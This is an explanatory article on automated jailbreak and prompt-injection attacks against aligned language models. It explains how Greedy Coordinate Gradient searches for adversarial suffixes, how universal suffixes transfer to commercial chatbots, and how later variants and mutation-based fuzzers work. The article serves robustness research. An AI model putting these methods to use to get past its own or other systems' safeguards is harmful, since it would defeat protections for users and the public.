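# Adversarial attacks on aligned language models: gradient-guided search and mutation as tests of refusal

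## Refusal training, jailbreaks and what an attacker can see

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input built to make the model produce what its developer trained it to withhold. People write many of these inputs by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also published programs that write them. Such a program tries a wording, measures how close the model came to complying, changes the wording and tries again. Some use gradients, which are derivatives that estimate how the output would shift if the input changed. Others mutate existing prompts and keep the variants that score best. Researchers run these searches mostly to test refusal robustness, which is how reliably a model keeps refusing when someone searches for wordings that get past its refusals. A model that refuses a harmful request in plain words may still answer the same request worded differently.

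### From next-token prediction to refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1$ to $x_n$, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole phrase of $H$ tokens is then a product, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write as

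$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1}).$$

Suppose a user asks for a fairy tale and the model gives "Once" a probability of 0.5, then "upon" 0.9, then "a" 0.98. Multiplying these gives the opening "Once upon a" a probability of about 0.44. The probability of a refusal is calculated the same way. After a dangerous request, the model gives most of the probability to the tokens of an apology and very little to the tokens of a helpful opening. The helpful opening's probability is still above zero, so an attacker can try to raise it.

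Training on web text alone does not produce this pattern. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, they fine-tuned it on examples of good answers written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. Labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

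Unlike that work, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) trained for harmlessness as a separate aim. The Anthropic team collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the better of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of the two. The aims conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A preference model trained on a mixture learned to reward helpful answers in most cases and polite refusals of harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022) then used AI feedback to train for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness only. In all of this work, refusal is a tendency that the weights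 pick up from examples rather than a rule someone writes into the model, and there is no guarantee that it extends to requests that look unlike those examples.

OpenAI has since moved away from the plain choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two versions of a technical question about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutral version in full and refused the slightly more suspicious one, though both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores how helpful the reply is and $s$ scores how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The model can do well by answering at a general level or offering safe alternatives. In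 a controlled comparison, this change made replies safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. It also made the absence of an apology weaker evidence that a safeguard has failed.

These methods are all called alignment, which Zou and colleagues use to mean ensuring that a model does not generate harmful content. They say this is the usual sense among people who work on language models, though elsewhere the word can mean the much broader project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Here, an "aligned" model is one with refusal training, though it may have other faults.

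### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that an attacker types to make a safety-trained model produce content it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker instead puts instructions in a document that the model reads on behalf of a user, who is the victim or at least a bystander. A harmless example is an email with a hidden line telling the recipient's AI assistant to write all its summaries in rhyme. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, call the first attacker a malicious user and the second a malicious third party, and note that only the second may have to hide the attack. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, jailbreaks are usually meant to produce content that harms the public, while injections are meant to harm particular users by leaking data, altering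 files or sending unauthorised emails. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise lists direct prompting and indirect prompt injection as separate classes of attack. The same search algorithm can often be used for both, but a defence against one may not stop the other, because a model can refuse every dangerous question and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### Three levels of access

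How well a search works depends on what it gets back from the model. For example, a bookshop's chatbot might be trained to refuse only one thing, giving away the endings of detective novels, and a customer might want an ending anyway. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three situations.

With white-box access, the customer has the model's weights and can inspect its internal states. They can also compute gradients to estimate, for each token in the request, which replacements would make the reply more likely to open with the murderer's name. With score access, the customer doesn't have the weights, but each query returns probabilities. If the chatbot refuses twice in identical words but the chance of a compliant first token rises from 1 percent to 3 percent, the customer knows that the second wording worked better. With text-only access, the customer sees only the two identical refusals and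 can't tell which wording worked better. Score access and text-only access both count as black-box access. NIST adds a gray-box range for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the parameters.

An attack transfers if a wording found on one model works on another, as when the customer experiments on a free model at home and then pastes the result into the shop's chatbot. It is universal if one string or template works for many requests, as when the same odd sentence gets the chatbot to reveal the endings of eighty different novels. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test requests on which the attack counts as successful, so 37 endings from 100 novels is an ASR of 37 percent. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides which attempts count. Researchers came to dispute how a judge should score replies that neither refuse nor give anything away,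 such as one that confidently names the wrong murderer.

### The ancestry in image classifiers

Most of this vocabulary predates chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change $r$ to a correctly classified picture $x$ that would make a network $f$ give it a label $l$ of their choice, so that $f(x+r) = l$. Changes too small to see were enough, and in one set of pictures the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. The researchers called such inputs adversarial examples.

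The attacks in the same paper transferred unevenly between networks. The researchers altered handwritten digits to fool one network and then fed them to others, whose error rates ranged from 2 to 87 percent depending on the pair. Three years later, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported a single faint pattern that changed the predicted label of most natural images when added to them and also transferred to other networks.

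Most of the defences that followed did badly. The standard attack follows the gradient of the classifier's error, nudging each pixel in whichever direction makes a mistake more likely. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven worked by spoiling the gradient while leaving the underlying weakness in place. One type, for instance, passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Since the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the researchers ran the step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, did live up to its inventors' modest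 claim of 47 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs.

By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test against adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked thirteen such defences and got past all of them, mostly with well-known tools. The defenders had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to fit their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge that the problem is still largely unsolved for images, and they doubt whether research on attacking and defending language models is making any progress.

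### Worst-case testing and the informed attacker

Much of this history comes down to a confusion between two kinds of test. An average-case test draws inputs from some ordinary distribution and counts failures. A worst-case test asks whether any permitted input causes a failure. In symbols, with $L$ for the size of the error and $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon$ for the changes an attacker may make, the two quantities are

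$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x),y)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Random noise can be a much weaker test than a deliberate attack. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, about half the digits were still classified correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none were under much fainter adversarial changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure. An adversary can search for failures deliberately instead of relying on chance.

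Safety evaluations of chatbots often measure average behavior. Yuan and colleagues, for example, tested their models on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. This is a sensible way to learn how a model responds to its users, but it cannot show what a determined search for failures would find, because almost none of the sampled users were conducting one.

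A worst-case test also has to specify what the attacker knows. Security researchers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on cryptography. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues allows a defender some secrets, as cryptographers allow secret keys, if they are easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. The design of a defence is much too hard to replace to qualify. Athalye and colleagues also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. A low success rate may only mean that the attack was poor.

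The weights of commercial chatbots are secret, and NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, so a white-box break of a downloadable model does not prove that an outsider could break a commercial one. It does show that the training method left a weakness, and outsiders can sometimes exploit it because attacks sometimes transfer between models. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge will also survive one with less. There is more disagreement about how much computing power to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues grant a great deal, because they consider a defence insecure if a day's work on rented processors can break it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) favours including the amount of computing used in the test, so that the test resembles what real attackers face. The first approach seems reasonable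 for finding out whether a weakness exists, and the second for measuring how much it matters.

### Why text was harder to attack

A program can change a pixel's brightness very slightly, but text is made of discrete tokens with nothing usable in between. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account by Zou, Wang and colleagues of their work, puts the vocabulary of a typical open model at about 32,000 tokens. A string of twenty tokens then has around $10^{90}$ possible values. The gradient describes infinitesimal changes, so it poorly predicts the effect of replacing one token with another.

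Rando and colleagues add two difficulties unrelated to gradients. First, jailbreaks have no natural limit on how much the input can change, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was. Attacks on image models have to keep the picture looking the same, which gives researchers a common limit for comparing them. Second, "harmful" has no formal definition, so there is no exact quantity to optimise.

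The best attacks available in mid-2023 were weak, as Carlini and colleagues found when they tried to make chatbots emit toxic words. They used the two strongest kinds of text search at the time, ARCA and GBDA, each of which chose thirty tokens. The chat format put its own marker after those tokens, so the attacker never controlled the end of the model's input. The searches aimed only at a toxic opening, since a model that starts that way tends to continue. With the chosen tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, an old model with no chat or safety training, 61 percent on a version of LLaMA tuned only for chat, and 8 percent on Vicuna, which had safety tuning. GBDA succeeded 1 percent of the time on Vicuna.

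Those last figures could mean that the safety tuning worked or that the attacks searched poorly. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on puzzles with known solutions. After "Barack", a model nearly always continues with "Obama", but in a rare context it will do something else, such as close a bracket. The researchers used brute force to find contexts that produced the rare token, then asked whether the attacks could find any context that did the same. ARCA solved 11 percent of the puzzles and GBDA 3 percent. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 31 and 10 percent. Because brute force took a lot of computation, all the puzzles used GPT-2, which is easier to attack than Vicuna. Since the attacks miss known solutions even on GPT-2, their failure on Vicuna hardly shows that no solutions exist there.

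Carlini and colleagues also attacked several open models that accept images along with text. Because pixel values are continuous, they could use ordinary gradient descent on the image, and this made every such model they tried produce the chosen toxic output in 100 percent of cases. The image attack had some advantage in the comparison, since it could alter a whole picture while the text attack had thirty tokens. Still, the result showed that safety-tuned language models would produce this output given the right numerical input. The only remaining question was whether any sequence of real tokens could have the same effect. The researchers conjectured that a better text search might find one. The following month, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the first gradient-guided text attack to do so reliably.

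## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: suffixes found with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that the algorithm chooses. Most suffixes read as gibberish, with jumbled word fragments, punctuation and bits of code, so a filter that measures how improbable a text is can often catch them. Zou and colleagues published the method in July 2023 and acknowledged that all its ingredients already existed in similar forms. They took a kind of target phrase that people already used in handwritten jailbreaks, adapted the token search of an earlier program called AutoPrompt, and ran the search on several requests and several models at once.

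### The target phrase

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that made the model more likely to open its reply by agreeing and restating the request ("Sure, here is", followed by whatever the user asked for). They relied on the model's tendency to continue as it began. They didn't target a complete harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and the one an attacker wrote down may be unlikely for that particular model. An answer written for one request would also be useless as a target for the next.

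The restatement keeps the search on topic. If the attacker optimized only for the word "Sure", the search might find a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The reply would then begin with "Sure" but contain nothing harmful.

With $x^\star$ for the target phrase and $H$ for its length in tokens, the quantity to minimise is the phrase's negative log probability, known as the token-forcing loss:

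$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

For the bookshop chatbot that refuses to give away endings, the target phrase might be "The murderer is". Suppose the chatbot gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each conditional on the ones before. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.01, and the loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. If a new suffix doubles the last probability to 0.2, the loss drops to about 3.9. The search now has a better suffix to work from, even though a customer would probably notice no difference. The chatbot would still produce the phrase only one time in fifty.

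The loss is an imperfect guide to success because, as *Don't Say No* (2024) points out, it can be low on average while the first token remains unlikely. Probabilities of 0.01, 1 and 1 also give a loss of 4.6, but the chatbot would then start its reply with "The" only once in 100 times, compared with half the time in the earlier example. The other 99 times it would start with something else, most likely an apology.

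### Shortlisting with the gradient, then checking

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of twenty tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 640,000 ways to change a single token. The ideal greedy method would run the model on each one, keep the change that lowers the loss most, and repeat, but this is far too slow.

The gradient gives a cheap estimate instead. Mathematically, each token is a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all zero except for a 1 in that token's place. Everything the model does with this list afterwards is ordinary arithmetic on continuous quantities, so the attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to each entry. For position $i$ in the suffix, this gives

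$$\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|},$$

which is one number for every token in the vocabulary $V$. A large negative number means that a slight shift toward that token would lower the loss. A single backward pass through the model produces these estimates for all 640,000 replacements.

The trouble is that nobody can type a slight shift toward a token. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write the estimate as a first-order approximation. If $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the current token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) and $\mathbf{e}_v$ is the candidate's, the predicted change in the loss is

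$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (\mathbf{e}_v - \mathbf{e}_i) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}.$$

This prediction becomes less reliable the further apart the two embeddings are, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. At each step it takes the 256 most promising replacements for each of the twenty positions, picks 512 of these 5,120 at random, and runs the model on each resulting suffix to get its exact loss. GCG keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and computes a new gradient for the next step.

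A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each takes 256,000 evaluations, less than half of what a single step of the exhaustive method would need. A run of 204,800 evaluations against a model with 4 billion parameters took about an hour and a half on one high-end processor in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026).

Earlier programs already used most of GCG's method. HotFlip (2017) relied on the gradient alone and made whichever swap it ranked first. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Eric Wallace and colleagues searched for short strings that would disrupt a language system whatever text they were attached to. AutoPrompt (2020) added an exact check of several candidates. ARCA, one of the two searches that Carlini and colleagues had found too weak, computed gradients at several possible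 replacements as well as at the current token.

AutoPrompt, however, chose one position at each step and tried replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. This is the only change to the search that Zou and colleagues considered important, and it adds no computation, since both methods evaluate the same number of candidates per step. A likely reason it helps is that many positions have no good replacement at a given step, and when AutoPrompt picks one of them, it uses all of that step's evaluations on poor candidates.

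### AdvBench and the results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested the method on AdvBench, a benchmark they built from 500 harmful strings, such as threats, and 500 harmful requests. They wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the requests, then had a language model without safety training produce more in the same style. For a string, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the exact text, which averages sixteen tokens. For a request, any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success, and people sometimes had to judge what was reasonable.

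AdvBench became a standard test, though it is rather repetitive. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) noted in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that 25 of its requests contain the word "bomb", and they used a more varied selection of 50 requests instead.

In the attack on exact strings, the researchers ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings. For the requests, they ran one experiment in which they searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, and another in which they searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

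| Model and method | Exact strings | Requests, one suffix each | One suffix, 25 training requests | Same suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

Two other gradient methods, GBDA and PEZ, did not get either model to produce any of the exact strings and succeeded on at most 11 percent of the requests.

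AutoPrompt was already close to perfect on the requests given to Vicuna, so the advantage of searching all positions appears only on harder tasks. It is clearest on exact strings, where a vaguely compliant reply does not count and the search has to control each token of the output. These results supported Carlini and colleagues' conjecture about better text searches.

On Llama-2, a single GCG suffix optimized for 25 requests worked on 84 percent of new requests, while suffixes optimized for one request each worked only 56 percent of the time. This is surprising, because a suffix should be easier to find for one request than for 25. The discrepancy came up again in the later argument over transfer.

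### Optimising for several requests and models

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues gave each training request its own target phrase and summed the losses. They also summed the gradients, after scaling them so that no single request could dominate the shortlist. Starting with one request and adding the next only when the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones worked better than including all 25 from the beginning.

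Gradients can be added across models in the same way, as long as the models share a vocabulary, so that the entries of their gradients refer to the same tokens. The researchers combined two sizes of Vicuna this way, and in one run they also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They hoped that a suffix that had to work on several models would depend less on the peculiarities of any one.

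All this multiplies the computation, because the attacker has to check every candidate against every request. Hofer and colleagues' runs took about 22 hours when they optimised over eighteen tasks at once, compared with an hour and a half for one task. But the attacker only has to run the search once. Wallace and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that people can share a universal string freely and use it without the model's weights or any skill.

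### Transfer to commercial chatbots in 2023

GCG received most of its attention for its results on commercial models, whose weights the researchers didn't have. They produced two suffixes on the Vicuna models and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco together, then joined the three end to end to make a fourth. They tried the suffixes on 388 harmful requests. The rates are again in percent.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
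|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the numbers in the bottom row, which count a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. This is a fair measure of what an attacker with four tries could do, but a poor measure of how universal any one suffix was. For GPT-3.5, the best single short suffix succeeded about half as often as the four combined. The criterion for PaLM-2 was even looser, because that model's replies varied at random and the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies complied.

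In the run on four models, the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. Transfer improved during the first half and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling slightly. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting. Late in the run, the search was probably exploiting details of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models don't share.

They also proposed an explanation for the gap between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image classifiers had found that attacks transfer especially well from a copy to its original. If this explanation is right, Claude 2's score might be low partly because there was no similar copy of Claude to develop the attacks on. Claude's chat website also seemed to screen requests before they reached the model. Either possibility makes the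 2.1 percent score weak evidence that Claude 2 itself was hard to attack.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. The models in the table are also several generations old. The claim behind the numbers, that a suffix found using small open models would routinely work on models not used to find it, is still of interest.

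### The dispute over transfer

Meade and colleagues tested that claim on thirteen open models. They used the same combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, ran the search three times on each, and judged the replies with a classifier instead of checking for refusal phrases. They also subtracted the rate at which each model complied without a suffix, so that this compliance was not credited to the attack. They tested the suffixes on the same requests used to optimise them, which favoured the attack.

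Suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Some worked on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes didn't transfer in either direction between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Even with full access to the larger version, Meade and colleagues raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average.

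The models that held up best had all been trained for safety on preferences between answers, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic work described earlier. Others, including Vicuna, the source of most of the 2023 suffixes, had only learned to imitate examples of good answers. These models also refused many harmful requests when asked plainly, but GCG broke them faster and more often, and suffixes that worked on the requests used to find them mostly worked on new requests too.

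Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, and they noted that OpenAI might have patched either model in the meantime. They concluded that most GCG runs fail to find a suffix that transfers to the well-defended models, though such suffixes may exist, and that a suffix from one set of models usually fails on most others. They later gave the paper a more neutral title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

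A paper at a NeurIPS workshop the same year seemed to find the opposite. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* described GCG suffixes as inherently universal and transferable, even when the search had used only one request and one model. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, give a fuller version with somewhat different figures. They took $N = 50$ harmful requests $q_1, \dots, q_N$, searched for a suffix $x_i$ for each, and tried every suffix on every request. With $J(q,x)$ equal to 1 if the judge counts the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise, they compared three scores:

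$$\text{ASR}_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i, x_i), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} J(q_i, x_j), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{unv}} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i J(q_i, x_j).$$

The first uses each suffix on its own request, the second picks a suffix at random, and the third uses whichever suffix works on the most requests. On Llama-2, suffixes used on their own requests succeeded 34 percent of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88 percent of all requests (92 percent in the workshop paper). On the newer Llama-3, the figures were 2 and 18 percent. Even a suffix picked at random succeeded more often, on average, than the one the search had produced for the request.

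This is the same oddity as in the 2023 results for Llama-2, and Huang and colleagues offer several explanations. GCG stops far short of the best possible suffix, so each run's outcome depends heavily on luck, and choosing the best of fifty takes advantage of that. Results varied widely when they repeated the search from ten random starting points. Some requests also produced better suffixes than others, even after allowing for luck. Finally, the token-forcing loss may be a poor measure of what the attacker wants, which would explain why minimising it for one request isn't a good way to succeed on that request.

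The 88 percent figure is an optimistic estimate, because the researchers chose the best-scoring suffix using the same fifty requests on which they reported its score. They tested commercial models on fifty new requests, and those results were much closer to Meade and colleagues' findings. A plain GCG suffix from Llama-3 succeeded on 20 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, 2 percent to GPT-4o and none to GPT-4.

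Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "universal". Meade and colleagues' title says that the suffixes aren't universal, but it refers to universality across models, and they found that transfer between models is unreliable. Huang and colleagues' most striking result is that one suffix worked on many requests to the same model, which Meade and colleagues also saw on the weaker models.

The rest is largely a difference between typical runs and the best of many. Huang and colleagues say that fewer than a tenth of their suffixes were strongly universal and transferable. If that share held in general, three runs would have at most about a 27 percent chance of producing one, and fifty runs would very likely produce several if the share were close to a tenth. This calculation is rough, since Meade and colleagues optimised over 25 requests at a time and the share may differ there, but it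 suggests that both groups' results could come from the same distribution. An attacker who can run the search fifty times should worry a defender more than the average result implies, at least for models like Vicuna and Mistral. Huang and colleagues agree that transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 stayed fairly low even with the best suffix.

Other work supports the finding that a few suffixes are strong and many are weak. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), researchers produced more than a thousand suffixes on Google's Gemma 2, each for a single request. Most of them worked on at least 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines what the strong ones have in common. In many chat models, researchers can identify a refusal direction,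 a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Suffixes that push the model further from this pattern are more likely to transfer, and requests that activate it more strongly are harder to attack.

### Retests on newer models

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three newer open models. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 62.6 percent of AdvBench requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9 percent to Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0 percent to GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's open models. On requests for harmful code, GPT-OSS-20B's figure rose to 12.3 percent. Checking only for the absence of refusal phrases, instead of using GPT-4o, would have put Qwen's figure at 93.3 percent.

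Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Their data are consistent with that, but the three models come from three companies with different safety training, so size may not be the cause. Each run also evaluated only 20,000 candidates (200 steps of 100), less than a tenth of the original number. We can't infer from a 4 percent success rate in such a brief search how GPT-OSS-20B would fare against a full one.

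Suffixes seemed to transfer better in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The team optimised one suffix on Llama-2 for 20 requests from HarmBench, a later benchmark, and tested it on a standard set of 200. It worked on 43.7 percent of requests to Llama-2 and 44.8 percent of those to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model released two years after GCG. (The results table calls it Gemini 2.5 Flash.) Several open models were more vulnerable than Llama-2, with rates of 72.2 percent for Qwen2-7B and 79.0 percent for Mistral-7B. Gemma-7B, which had also resisted in Meade and colleagues' tests, complied with only 5.8 percent of requests. These rates include any requests that a model would have answered without the suffix, which Meade and colleagues subtracted from theirs.

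Hofer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much less often, but they studied prompt injection and counted an attack as successful only if an AI agent carried out a specific unauthorised action, such as sending a message. They put optimised tokens before and after the malicious instruction. This worked in about 24 percent of cases against Qwen3-4B, whose weights they had.

The researchers then tested injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B against other models. Of the injections optimised over several tasks, between 22 and 36 percent also worked on larger Qwen models. The success rate was below 2 percent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reached 7.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

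This 7.7 percent and Xiao and colleagues' 44.8 percent can both be right, because making an agent call the right tool with the right details is harder than getting a compliant answer, and the suffixes came from different models. Both groups found a Gemini model more susceptible than one might expect of a commercial system. The evidence so far is that gibberish from a small open model hardly ever works as an injection against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That doesn't show how they would respond to a jailbreak suffix, and the newest commercial models in any of these tests date from 2025.

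### What later versions changed

Many later attacks are variants of GCG. Most keep its basic loop but change the loss, how they choose candidates or how they allocate the search budget. AI agents have recently started to write variants too.

A model can produce the target phrase without complying with the request, and several changes to the loss address this. I-GCG uses more varied targets than "Sure, here is", with phrases that explicitly commit the model to a harmful answer. It also changes several tokens in one step and starts hard requests from suffixes that worked on easy ones. TAO-Attack, by Xu and colleagues, addresses two failures they saw in earlier methods. Sometimes the model produces the target phrase and then refuses, and sometimes it continues with something harmless, such as a program with a dangerous-sounding name that does nothing dangerous. TAO-Attack first penalises refusals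 that follow the target phrase and then, once the model reliably produces the phrase, penalises harmless continuations instead.

Xu and colleagues also changed how candidate tokens are shortlisted. GCG can rank a token highly just because its embedding is far from the current one, even if it lies in a poor direction. Their method first keeps the tokens whose direction best matches the gradient, then considers step size.

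On AdvBench, TAO-Attack had a reported success rate of 100 percent against three models from 2023, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, compared with 98, 54 and 92 percent for plain GCG. But I-GCG also scored 100 percent on all three in the same comparison, so these tests can no longer distinguish between the best methods.

I-GCG's perfect score also depended on the task. When Xiao and colleagues used it to find a single suffix for many requests, it succeeded on only 29.8 percent of requests to Llama-2, well below plain GCG's 43.7 percent. Xu and colleagues had instead searched for a new suffix for each request. A method can be excellent at that and mediocre at finding a universal suffix, so researchers need to report which task a success rate measures.

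Huang and colleagues followed up their finding with IRIS, which adds the refusal direction to the loss so that the search favors suffixes that both make the target phrase likely and keep the model's internal refusal signal weak. When suffixes were tested on the requests they were optimized for, this raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3 from 2 to 58 percent. The best universal suffix also transferred better to GPT-4o, succeeding 22 percent of the time instead of 2. The size of the gain supports their suspicion that the original loss was part of the problem.

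Xiao and colleagues kept GCG's loop but divided its 500 steps differently. Instead of one long run, their method makes ten runs of 30 steps, picks the four most promising suffixes and continues each for another 50. When it chooses between suffixes, it gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss, since the average can look good even when the hardest requests make no progress. The success rate on Llama-2 rose from 43.7 to 78.7 percent, and the average over seven other models from 52.5 to 69.7 percent, though Gemma-7B rose only from 5.8 to 7.2 percent. The overall improvement fits well with Huang and colleagues' account of GCG as a search that depends a lot on luck, where several short attempts and a sensible choice between them beat one long attempt.

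It is also unclear how much the gradient contributes. Hofer and colleagues ran a version of GCG on Qwen3-4B that proposed replacement tokens at random and kept everything else the same, including the exact check of every candidate. On the two groups of tasks they tried, the random version succeeded about 33 percent of the time and the gradient version about 25 percent. They tested one small model on prompt injection, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks. But the comparison that Zou and colleagues made in 2023 couldn't have shown whether the gradient was necessary, because the three methods they compared with GCG all used gradients too.

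## GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN: prompts found by mutation

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, both published in 2023, use no gradients. They start from jailbreaks that people have written, change the wording, and keep the variants that score best. These prompts are long and odd but readable, so they get past filters that catch GCG's gibberish. GPTFuzzer also works when the attacker can only send prompts and read the model's replies.

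### From crashing programs to jailbreaking chatbots

The idea comes from fuzzing, a way of testing software that Barton Miller and colleagues introduced in 1990. A tester feeds a program huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and waits for it to crash. Modern fuzzers such as AFL begin with a pool of valid inputs, called seeds. AFL picks a seed, alters it, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, or runs code that no earlier input had reached, the altered input joins the pool and may be altered again. A fuzzer testing an image viewer might start with an ordinary photograph and, after many small changes, produce a file with a stated width of a billion pixels.

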